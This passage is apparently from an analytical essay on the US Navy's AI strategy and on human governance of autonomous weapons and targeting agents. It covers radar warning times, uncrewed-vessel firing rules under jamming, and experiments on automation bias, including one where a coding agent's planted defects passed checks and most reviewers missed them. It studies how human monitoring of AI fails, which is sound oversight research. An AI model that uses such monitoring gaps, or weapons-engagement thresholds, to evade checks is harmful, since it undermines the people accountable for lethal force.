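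One weakness of mean time to effect is that it ignores whether an update is correct. In the same example, cutting the testing step from six days to one would improve the Navy's figure as much as cutting five days of waiting for a satellite connection. A faulty update that reached the fleet early would improve it too. The Navy also needs to count how often its updates are correct.

Cao also ordered the department to create an "AI War Council" by the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ends on 31 December 2026. The council will prioritise uses of AI and can "pre-authorize wartime modifications to data sharing, classification, and AI deployment authorities". Its members could thus govern in advance by agreeing that, once a war starts, certain commanders may share data more widely or put new software on ships without the usual permissions. As DefenseScoop quotes it, this power does not extend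 to pre-authorising strikes, but allowing a less-tested targeting tool aboard in wartime would affect every strike that relied on it.

The council settles some questions at the top in advance, but the Navy also wants to "push risk determinations to the lowest level". People close to a mission often know best what they need and can decide quickly, but they may not know what is wrong with the software. The Gettysburg crew, for example, didn't know that their IFF equipment was faulty. Junior officers can judge a risk sensibly only if they get the fault reports.

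The strategy's most noticed line is that a wartime footing ensures that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*. The line repeats a sentence from a January 2026 memo by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the sentence under the heading "Speed Wins" and did not define "alignment". In AI research, alignment is the match between what a system does and what its developers and users intend, and The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* interprets the word that way. But the passage is about adoption rates and cycle times, so Hegseth might instead have meant agreement among offices. If The Decoder is right, the Navy is accepting that some software on its ships will not do exactly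 what the crew wants.

Whether that is wise depends on the software and the circumstances at the time. Delay allows harm that the system would have prevented, while haste allows errors that more testing would have caught. The Patriot failure at Dhahran is a good argument for haste, since engineers had the correction ready. The Gettysburg case can be used to argue for either, because a faster cycle might have delivered a repair sooner and more testing might have found the fault before the ship sailed. Delaying software that ranks possible targets does very little harm in a quiet month. In his memo, Hegseth tells officials to weigh such risks as if the country were at war, which makes delay look harmful even then.

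### How long a missile gives the crew

The case from speed is strongest for a missile that flies just above the waves. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides such a missile until it is close. The atmosphere bends the beams slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is. On that assumption, the horizon of an antenna *h* metres above the sea is about 4.12√*h* kilometres away. The missile's own height adds to the distance in the same way, so the radar can first detect it at

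*d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)* kilometres,

where *h₁* is the height of the antenna and *h₂* that of the missile. For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, *d* is about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in 92 seconds. At 900 metres per second it takes 31. A taller mast helps less than one might hope, because of the square root: doubling the antenna's height to 40 metres adds less than 8 kilometres.

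The crew can't use all of this time. The computer needs several radar returns to form a track and classify it, and the interceptor needs time to fly out. If the ship has to hit the missile at least *R* kilometres away, the missile flies at *v* kilometres per second, the interceptor averages *u*, and tracking and classification take *p* seconds, then the time left for a human decision is

*(d − R)/v − R/u − p*.

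If *R* is 3 kilometres, *u* is 0.6 kilometres per second and *p* is 10 seconds, the slower missile leaves 67 seconds for a person to decide and the faster one leaves 12. These are round numbers for illustration and don't describe a real ship. A trained officer can examine one track and give a considered answer in 67 seconds. With only 12, the officer has time to press a button but hardly any to find out why an aircraft isn't answering the identification query.

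Crews would also like time for a second shot if the first one misses. If they need five seconds to see the result, allowing for another interceptor cuts the time to decide on the slower missile to 52 seconds. The faster missile leaves no time for a second shot, even with instant tracking and no human decision, because the ship would have to launch its first interceptor about three seconds before the missile came over the horizon. Automatic fire would still help by moving the single interception from 3 kilometres away to about 7.5, but the ship would have to launch two interceptors together or rely on its guns and decoys if a single interceptor missed.

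The number of missiles matters as much as their speed. Suppose eight of the slower missiles come over the horizon together and an officer needs 20 seconds to judge each one. The officer can judge only three in 67 seconds. With a human in the loop, the other five get through unless somebody else approves those shots, whereas a ship with a human on the loop fires at all eight. In the earlier model, *r* is three-eighths, and firing by default is clearly better if the crew is sure that no friendly aircraft are nearby.

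The same formula shows how quickly the urgency can disappear when the object or the sensor changes.

| Object | Radar | Greatest distance at first detection | Time to reach the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 5 m, 900 m/s | On the ship, at 20 m | 28 km | 31 seconds |
| Missile at 5 m, 300 m/s | On the ship, at 20 m | 28 km | 92 seconds |
| Missile at 5 m, 300 m/s | On an aircraft above the ship, at 7,500 m | 366 km | 20 minutes |
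| Drone at 100 m, 50 m/s | On the ship, at 20 m | 60 km | 20 minutes |
| Airliner at 10,000 m, 250 m/s | On the ship, at 20 m | 430 km | 29 minutes |

These distances are upper limits. A small drone may be too faint to detect at 60 kilometres, and an enemy may launch from much closer than the horizon. Still, a radar aircraft can extend a minute and a half of warning to 20 minutes, as long as the link between the aircraft and the ship works. But more time doesn't guarantee a better decision. The captain of USS Vincennes had over three and a half minutes and still made a mistake.

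The argument from speed is sound for the last minute of a missile attack, and the Navy accepted it decades ago when it gave Aegis and Phalanx their automatic modes. A captain who switches to one of these modes as an attack begins is making the decision there is still time to make. The argument doesn't support moving people out of decisions that allow more time.

### Work that can wait

Much of naval warfare is slower than air defence. A staff planning a strike on a fixed target, such as a port or an airfield, may have hours or days, and the target will not move while a lawyer takes another look at the photographs. But a truck that launches a missile and drives away may be within reach for only a few minutes. The strike team then faces time pressure closer to that of air defence, usually with more civilians nearby.

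The Decoder reports that a Navy AI program cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. If a person then spent two hours checking the plan, the whole job would take two hours and ten minutes, still nearly 99 per cent less time than before. But that is 13 times as long as the machine takes alone, and an office that judges itself by speed will notice that the human check is now the slowest step.

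Some of the Navy's language encourages that kind of thinking. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that the service measures how much it has shortened the decision loop, and asked, "can we get that down to infinitesimally small numbers?" Taken literally, that goal would leave no time for a human decision inside the loop. Fanelli was explaining how the Navy compares investments, and probably wasn't proposing a rule for weapons.

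The strategy is mostly about adapting quickly between engagements, rather than firing quickly during them. *The Quick and the Dead*, a report by Clark, Crone and Patt for the Hudson Institute think tank, argues that a force that adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively defeat one with better equipment and more firepower. A navy could learn about a new drone on Monday, send every ship a better way to recognise it by Friday, and still require an officer to approve each shot on Saturday. The case for learning quickly is therefore no reason to take the officer out of the firing decision, although it will put pressure on the people who test the updates.

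The volume of data is a better reason for governance, but only at the early steps of the kill chain. Software might sort 10,000 radar and camera reports a day and pass 20 to an analyst. Nobody could read all 10,000 carefully, so a person has to set the filter and trust it. The analyst can easily review 20, so the volume of data is no reason to stop a person from deciding on each of those. But the analyst can't correct for what the filter drops. If it drops the one report showing that a suspected missile boat is a fishing vessel, the person who set the filter has more influence over the strike than the analyst does, and probably doesn't know that the boat exists.

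### One operator and many vessels

The Navy wants many more uncrewed ships. In April 2026 Rebecca Gassler, who runs the Navy's buying of robotic and autonomous systems, and Rear Adm. Derek Trinque, its director of surface warfare, told a Senate subcommittee in a joint statement that such vessels are "a critical component of the future Navy" (Gassler and Trinque, 2026, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*). At the hearing, a senator asked how much money would go to the payloads that make them lethal (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Defense One (2026) expects drones to go aboard existing destroyers and frigates in containers, and new medium-sized uncrewed ships to change the look of the fleet faster. It also reports that human decision-making remains central to command.

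Uncrewed ships reduce the number of sailors the Navy needs only if running them doesn't take just as many people ashore. If each vessel needs *a* minutes of attention an hour, one operator can handle at most 60/*a* of them. An operator who has to steer a vessel all the time can handle only one, but could look after up to ten if each followed its route by itself and needed six minutes of attention an hour. The Navy does not seem to have published the ratio of vessels to operators it has in mind.

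A ratio based on an average like this can work on patrol but fail during an attack. Ten vessels in one stretch of sea may go a week without needing anything from their operator and then all come under attack in the same minute. If the operator needs 30 seconds to judge each engagement and has 67 seconds in total, the operator can decide for only two of the vessels, and the other eight follow whatever default somebody set beforehand.

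More operators would solve much of this. The Navy could have one person supervise the navigation of ten vessels and call in nine others when an attack seems likely, much as a ship's crew goes to its battle stations. It would have to pay to keep trained people on standby, so the argument from numbers depends on how much the Navy is willing to spend. The argument is also stronger for navigation than for missile launches. A supervisor can reasonably set speed and route limits for ten vessels at once, because a vessel that takes a poor route can usually turn round. Even where people no longer steer each vessel, the Navy might still require them to approve each launch, because a missile can't come back.

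### When the link drops

An operator ashore can control a distant vessel only through a radio or satellite link, and a capable enemy will try to jam it. Tangredi's forecast about wartime seems to rest on a similar worry, since the Triton drone depends on people thousands of miles away.

Lost communications affect crewed and uncrewed ships very differently. A destroyer that loses contact with headquarters still has its captain and a few hundred sailors. Caudle would give that captain more authority in advance, which keeps a person in charge of every shot. The AI strategy fits the same pattern because it puts software next to the crew. It calls for language models and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to run aboard ships and keep working when the enemy has cut communications. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick thinks a ship's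 second-in-command should ask whether such software will work without a satellite link, and whether sailors will trust it enough to use it but still think for themselves.

Losing the link to an uncrewed vessel removes both the human in the loop and the human on the loop. A supervisor who can't reach the vessel can't veto anything, so the risk of jamming is no reason to prefer a human veto over human approval. The choice is between a vessel that holds fire when it loses contact and one that carries on within limits people set before it sailed.

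The enemy can exploit either default. If a vessel stops firing when it loses contact, the enemy can disarm it with a jammer that costs far less than the vessel. If it keeps firing, the enemy can use jamming to choose when it operates without supervision, perhaps while fishing boats or a neutral tanker are passing.

A navy can reduce the problem by making the rule depend on the target. A vessel out of contact might be allowed to shoot down missiles coming straight at it, but never to start an attack on another ship. Little else at sea looks like an incoming missile, and the vessel could be destroyed if it waited. It might also turn for home after a few hours without contact. Someone has to set these limits before the vessel leaves port, because they may be impossible to change once the link is lost.

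## What does a person in a governance role do?

A person who governs a weapon instead of deciding each shot approves it for a particular use, sets its limits in advance (before a vessel leaves port, for example), watches how it behaves, stops it when it goes wrong and checks afterwards what it did. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, groups such duties under certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

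### Before the operation

Someone first has to test the system and approve it for a stated use. The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It also requires senior commanders to use a weapon only in ways consistent with its testing and approval. For weapons that need senior approval, a substantial change in the software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures can require a new review.

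Showing that errors are rare takes many trials. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below one in 100. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The trials must also resemble the real operation, so if an enemy invents a new decoy, some of the evidence becomes out of date.

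The operators need a qualification too. Deveraux suggests a course with evaluated, simulated missions, like the one the Army runs for soldiers who call in artillery and air strikes. The level of command that can release a weapon would depend on the weapon. A division might control one that operates deep in enemy territory, while a battalion could release a less controversial one.

Commanders then set the limits. Deveraux's planning checklist covers routes, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long a system may go without human contact. Deveraux would rather forbid particular actions than permit only a short list of easily recognised targets, because a short list makes the weapon less useful. The drawback is that a weapon with a list of forbidden targets may attack anything nobody thought to forbid, which a list of permitted targets would prevent.

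The commander also has to decide how sure the software must be before it fires. The earlier trade-off between wrong strikes and missed threats applies here to one object at a time. If the object has a probability *p* of being a real threat, a wrong strike does *W* units of harm and a missed threat does *M*, firing is better when

*p > W/(W + M)*.

Choosing this threshold means choosing how much harm is acceptable, even if the order contains only a number.

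The software can also return a case to a person, but the delay does harm *K*. If the person always answers correctly, returning the case is best whenever *K* is smaller than both *pM*, the expected harm of holding fire, and *(1 − p)W*, the expected harm of firing. If *M* = 1 and *W* = 99, the firing threshold is 0.99. With plenty of time, *K* might be 0.2, and the software sends a person every object that scores between 0.2 and 0.998. With little time, *K* might be 0.8, and the range shrinks to between 0.8 and about 0.992. If the delay does as much harm as missing the threat, the software returns no cases.

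Real people make mistakes, which narrows the range further. The scores also have to be accurate, so that 99 in 100 of the objects scored 0.99 are threats. Testers can check this only in conditions they have thought to reproduce.

### During and afterwards

While the system runs, a supervisor watches for failure and for drift, the gradual worsening of performance as conditions move away from those in the tests. The directive's senior reviewers must confirm before fielding that somebody is monitoring changes in the surroundings, the incoming data and the way crews use the weapon. (People are poor at watching a reliable machine for long, as the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* warns.)

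Monitoring engagements is a poor way to detect faults because there are so few engagements. If a fault makes one engagement in ten wrong, there is a 43 per cent chance that the first eight will all be right. The system makes far more routine classifications, so monitoring those can reveal a fault before the weapon fires at anything.

A supervisor who sees a fault must be able to suspend the system. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, call for built-in cutoffs and for warnings that reach a person early enough "to enable response before consequence". A supervisor will hesitate to use a cutoff if nobody can do the job without the machine. Babick, who works for the defence technology company EdgeRunner, wants crews to keep practising the manual procedure and wants software that fails "loudly enough that watch standers notice".

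Afterwards, people audit the logs. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) proposes that units keep records of the software version, the mission orders, the tasks that AI agents gave one another and every human intervention. Deveraux recommends a shared database of mishaps like the one for aviation safety. The Pentagon requires more testing when engineers change the software after its first operational tests.

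An auditor can't tell from a log alone whether an engagement was right. If a vessel attacks a fishing boat that it mistook for a missile boat, its log will record a successful attack on a missile boat. Annett and Giordano warn that commanders can come to judge results by the same data used to make the decision. The auditor therefore needs outside evidence, such as photographs of the wreckage or another ship's radar recording.

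### A 12-hour patrol by ten vessels

In this invented example, a commander ashore sends ten uncrewed vessels to watch for enemy missile boats from 18:00 to 06:00. The patrol area is 60 nautical miles by 40 and contains a shipping lane and a few fishing boats. Each vessel carries radar, cameras, decoys, short-range interceptors and two anti-ship missiles.

The vessels may fire interceptors on their own only at an object that is inbound, faster than 400 knots, below 200 feet, not identifying itself as friendly and on course to pass within half a mile. The software must also give the object at least a 0.99 probability of being a missile. No interceptor's path may come within three miles of a known aircraft or crewed ship. A vessel may fire two interceptors at one object, and the whole force may fire six in an hour before an officer has to approve more. The commander also keeps friendly aircraft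 from flying low through the area. Firing authority ends at 06:00 even if nobody cancels it.

The cap of six would stop the automatic defence after three missiles, which would be hard to justify on a destroyer with hundreds of people aboard. Here a missed missile would mean losing a vessel but no lives, so *M* is lower and the commander can accept a tight cap and a high threshold.

| Situation | Vessel in contact | Vessel out of contact |
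|---|---|---|
| Navigation and tracking | Acts alone | Acts alone |
| Object that meets the missile rule | Fires, then reports | May fire two interceptors in all during the first 30 minutes, then only evades and uses decoys |
| Slow drone or unclear aircraft | Asks an officer | Moves away |
| Suspected missile boat | Tracks it, and attacks only if an officer orders it | Keeps its distance |
| Fault in the identification equipment | Holds fire and asks | Holds fire |
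| Person in the water | Asks an officer | Stays nearby and transmits the position |

Headquarters broadcasts a coded message every ten minutes that renews or withdraws the authority to fire. The vessels can receive it without transmitting signals that an enemy could home in on. The U.S. Naval Institute expected in 2023 that uncrewed vessels would have to work for longer without radio and classify more threats themselves. After two hours without a message, a vessel locks its weapons and sails to a meeting point outside the area. The Air Force's Global Hawk drone is a precedent, since it lands itself at an emergency airfield if it loses its link, according to Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

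The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vessel that had lost communications from choosing targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 version omits that rule. It requires a weapon that can't finish an engagement within its limits to stop or get an operator's input. It also lets "operator-supervised" weapons defend uncrewed vessels against objects without senior review. It isn't obvious that a weapon is still supervised when the link is down, so a careful commander would settle that before the patrol.

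These people share the work:

| Person | Duty |
|---|---|
| Test official | Certifies the software version and states the conditions in which it worked |
| Commander | Sets the limits and acceptable harm, starts the patrol and answers for it |
| Lawyer | Reviews the limits before departure |
| Watch supervisor | Monitors all ten vessels |
| Three engagement officers | Decide the cases that vessels return |
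| Technical officer | Watches for drift and faulty equipment |
| Outside auditor | Keeps a copy of the logs and checks them against other evidence |

The supervisor and the technical officer may each suspend firing without asking, but only the commander may restore it.

At 23:40 an object that meets the rule comes over the horizon. The nearest vessel fires two interceptors, and the supervisor learns of it seconds later. The commander made the human decision about that shot before 18:00.

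At 01:15 another vessel reports an unlit boat and a 0.93 probability that it is a missile boat. An engagement officer sends a second vessel to look. After 25 minutes, the second vessel's camera shows fishing nets, and the officer tells both vessels to leave the boat alone.

At 02:30 the weather worsens. The vessels normally label about one small boat in 50 as military, but now they label one in eight. All ten run the same software, and spray on the cameras seems to be causing errors. The technical officer suspends all firing because they can't tell whether missile identification is affected.

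One vessel, which the enemy has been jamming since 02:10, doesn't receive the order. Its authority to fire will lapse at 02:40, so for ten minutes it may still fire under a rule that headquarters has withdrawn. The commander accepted that risk by choosing a 30-minute limit. A shorter limit would have reduced the risk, but the enemy could then have disarmed the vessel sooner by jamming it. Who is to blame if the vessel hits the wrong object in those ten minutes is a separate and harder problem.

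### Monitoring, checkpoints or command

Three proposals divide the work of governance differently. Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-minute human approval is least reliable in combat, where time is short and the operator knows no more than the machine.

In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, but any given white van may be harmless, so soldiers look at how it moves, when, and what it is near. Santoro reasons that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, a model can in principle use them too. Any way of acting on them trades missed threats against harm to innocent people, and leaders should set that balance when they design the system. Operators would then watch for systemic failure, as the technical officer did at 02:30, and not second-guess single engagements.

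Critics object that combat is too novel for a model to learn. Santoro replies that a stressed operator would be no better at handling a situation unlike anything in the data. This is convincing for the operators Santoro has in mind, who have almost no time and no extra information. But a person can often find out more, and the argument doesn't cover those cases. The officer who had 25 minutes and sent a second vessel to look at the unlit boat didn't need better intuition than the software. Engineers could program a system to seek more information, though only in ways they had thought of.

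Annett and Giordano involve people more directly in decisions to use force. In their model, SYNTHComm (synthesised command), designers build in the basic logic, commanders set the mission's limits, and field supervisors can override or halt the system. Software that sorts intelligence has more autonomy, but designating or engaging a target requires immediate human approval. Annett and Giordano accept that approval causes delay and argue that the delay allows better judgement.

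Annett and Giordano's 2026 version is more flexible. They list five levels of autonomy, from software that only recommends to systems that direct themselves in complex surroundings. Across these levels, the human role moves from making decisions towards setting limits in advance. They require auditable logs and a human in the loop at "defined escalation thresholds". In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), authority shifts among people in, on and "near" the loop as tempo and the risk of escalation change. A person near the loop influences thresholds and intent.

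SYNTHComm leaves two practical problems unsolved. High risk calls for more human involvement and a shortage of time allows less, but the model has no rule for cases that involve both, such as a missile boat that seems about to fire during a crisis. A checkpoint also works only if the software detects that it has reached one. A vessel that has mislabelled a small aircraft as a missile won't request permission to shoot at an aircraft. Thresholds set in shots, minutes or miles are safer because they don't depend on the label.

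Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, would command AI agents like subordinates. The commander states an intent, sets criteria for aborting the mission and trusts each agent only with tasks it has qualified for. A general score isn't enough because an agent's performance can vary widely between tasks. When the research organisation METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, all six of its attempts at a 30-hour robotics task succeeded. Yet it twice got a ten-second task wrong, although a model from three years earlier had managed that one.

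Nichols points out an important limit to the comparison with subordinates, which is that a thousand agents may share the same flaw, while one soldier's bad day doesn't affect a thousand others. Communicating intent clearly to machines across a distributed team is also still a major scientific hurdle, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

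Nichols's experience is with dozens of agents that search for underpriced computer hardware, where mistakes cost only money, and Nichols admits that this experience doesn't carry over to combat. The article proposes year-long trials, each with ten people and an agentic unit, starting with intelligence and cyber work, and says to "hold the line before kinetic force". It therefore gives little support to letting vessels fire by themselves. The Pentagon is nevertheless planning a new command for autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo came two months after Hegseth proposed the command.

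Under Santoro's proposal, a threshold fixed before departure would determine whether to attack the unlit boat. SYNTHComm would require a person's approval to attack, as would Nichols for now. The patrol's orders follow SYNTHComm for attacks on ships, where there is time to look again. They follow Santoro for incoming missiles, which arrive too quickly for a second look.

### What targeting agents leave to people

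Current agentic targeting tools do much of the searching but leave strike decisions to people. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options within seconds. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes ‘Agent Network’ to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the tool "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders stay in charge of every decision. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen similarly expects staff officers to manage the systems, verify their recommendations and take over if networks fail.

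In this description, a commander is in the loop for the strike, while someone else governs the search by deciding what the agents may read and which findings they should show. That person should also limit the rate of findings, because if they arrive faster than officers can verify them, some will wait or go forward without a proper check.

Governing the agents may be harder than governing ten vessels, because the department may not know how many agents it has. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official says that people in the department can build their own agents, that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official isn't directly involved in Agent Network, so the warning concerns the department as a whole.

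Nichols suggests counting agents the way the military counts other forces. Each unit would report how many agents it has, whose authority they are under, which missions they have qualified for, and how many further agents they have created. Without this list, an office can't be sure of suspending a faulty agent everywhere it runs.

### Deciding earlier with less information

The main objection to the governance role is that it moves the decision to use force to an earlier time, when people know less. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience that this is unacceptable in close ground combat. A child crouched by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer intent from the whole scene, which nobody can fully describe beforehand. ARI similarly worries that armed forces now use AI in a wider range of situations than they used older, more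 bounded systems.

Ramos's story also shows that late information can be of little help. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos's platoon was 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, so Ramos authorised fire, which hit the wrong location and wounded two American soldiers. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but Ramos would still leave the decision with a person.

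Shany's *Programmed to Obey* (2025) opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. The argument rests on the importance of a human capacity to act, so better test results alone wouldn't refute it.

Supporters of governance reply that calm planning and testing can produce fewer mistakes than a rushed approval. CNA (2018), a US defence research organisation, recommended judging human control by whether it reduces inadvertent engagements, and using several safeguards together to reduce them. Deveraux argues that lawful planning by a trained staff should count as the human judgement that US policy requires.

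That is reasonable if the plan is specific. But Deveraux also wants to redefine the loop to include every choice about a weapon's design and use. Every weapon would then be under human control by definition, even a carelessly laid sea mine, and knowing that a human was in control would not help the public judge whether a weapon was safe.

A rough comparison shows when each side is right. Let *a* be the share of cases that a tested rule gets wrong even in the conditions its authors expected, *d* the share in which something important has changed since they set it, and *q* the share that a person gets wrong at the moment of action. If the rule fails whenever something important has changed, it makes fewer mistakes roughly when

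*a + d < q*.

The following figures are invented, but they illustrate a real difference between two cases. For a sea-skimming missile, *a* might be 1 per cent and *d* almost zero, because the target will still be a missile when the rule is applied. An officer with 12 seconds to decide might be wrong 10 per cent of the time, so the rule is better. For a building on a target list, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each hour that civilians move in. By the twelfth hour, *d* is about 11 per cent and the rule is wrong about 12 per cent of the time. An officer with 20 minutes and a live picture might be wrong 5 per cent of the time, so the officer does better than the rule.

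The reply is therefore strongest when the target is physically distinctive, the tests resemble the operation, and the person on duty has neither time nor extra information. The objection is right when the meaning of what a sensor detects depends on context, or when waiting would reveal more. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, in structured airspace or on the open ocean. But some waters are cluttered, including the Strait of Hormuz, where the Vincennes shot down an airliner.

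A commander can also reduce *d* by setting limits that expire sooner. If someone rechecks each building every hour, the chance that civilians have moved in since the last check never rises much above 1 per cent. But if a check takes five minutes, rechecking 50 buildings takes more than four hours of work every hour, so the commander needs five people doing nothing else. At that rate, renewing the limits is almost the same job as approving each strike.

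## Can people reliably approve or supervise what a machine does?

Whether an officer does better than a tested rule depends on how often the officer is wrong. The figures given for that so far have been illustrative, but experiments provide some real ones. Most of these experiments measure either automation bias or algorithm aversion, which are opposite mistakes. Automation bias is uncritical trust in a machine, which the Patriot crews' training encouraged. It lets wrong strikes through, and can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is reliable, which can leave a ship without an interceptor because nobody approved the launch.

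### Cadets and soldiers with an AI adviser

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports one of the few direct tests on future officers. The researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

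On the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets also switched more often for an AI that had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than for one still in testing (4.6 per cent), while the public switched at nearly the same rate for both.

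The study can't establish that military training explains the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, little better than chance, and someone who is guessing has no strong reason to prefer their own answer. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

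The result on aversion is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. But the analysis covers 516 trials, and there were only about 524 easy trials with AI advice in total (236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice). The analysis therefore seems to include nearly all of these trials, and many of the "rejections" may have come from cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

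The public's answers came from a larger experiment with the same task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attributed the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. Their measure includes switches to both right and wrong answers, so it tracks how much people rely on AI rather than how often AI misleads them. They also argued that the public could reasonably represent the junior personnel who identify aircraft. The West Point results count against this, because the cadets followed wrong advice less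 than half as often as the public did.

Aversion appears more clearly in Israel. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026; abstract reprinted in Bruce Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

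This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a computer, but weaker evidence that they can catch its mistakes. An officer might approve 60 per cent of the software's targets and 70 per cent of the analysts', and still approve every wrong one. Because approval rates don't measure whether the approvals were correct, closing the gap between the two rates is an improvement only if the software's targets are as good as the analysts'.

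In an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets 12 short clips each of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The cadets operated a simulated remote gun and had orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on how often the cadets made the correct decision.

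The cadets made enough mistakes that the labels could have helped them. If the researchers' model is an ordinary logit, its estimates imply that in the sharper clips of one scenario the cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when the stranger held a camera. The cadets may have ignored the labels because Dobos and colleagues had warned them that the labels might be wrong. With 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

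Other military studies asked people about their trust in AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges on what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants often doubted a robot adviser's moral authority, and none described following it blindly. What people do with the advice is better evidence than these descriptions, because people rarely describe themselves as following anything blindly.

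### When people can't check, or don't

People deferred to a machine far more when they had almost no way to check its advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) asked 135 participants to imagine directing drone strikes. In each round, eight images appeared for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer at random.

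The participants' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3 per cent of their answers, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. Reversing that many answers at random would have left them about 46 per cent accurate, so they were somewhat more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task did not model real targeting procedure, and a drone crew can usually look at a building for longer than the participants could.

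The Australian cadets could see the scene and ignored the AI, whereas these participants had only a fading memory and deferred to the robot. That contrast fits Baum and Laux's test of whether a person could have reached the same judgement independently. In the invented patrol, the engagement officer who sent a second vessel to look at the unlit boat could have reached that judgement independently. An officer who saw only the label "missile boat" and a probability would have been more like the participants with the robot.

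Independent evidence helps only if the person looks at it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each do six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, test it and ask the agent questions, and they decided when to move on.

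In the first round, the participants fixed ten of the 36 hidden defects, or 27.8 per cent. In the earlier model's terms, *r* was 1 and *c* was 0.28. The participants also did not know when they had failed, and rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79 per cent of the misses. Those who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed one. Over both rounds, beginners in the programming language fixed 16.7 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1 per cent, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

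Targeting is very different from programming, but an officer reviewing a strike plan written by an AI agent would be in a similar position to a code reviewer. The officer would have a finished plan that looks right and has passed its checks, and would be allowed to examine it further.

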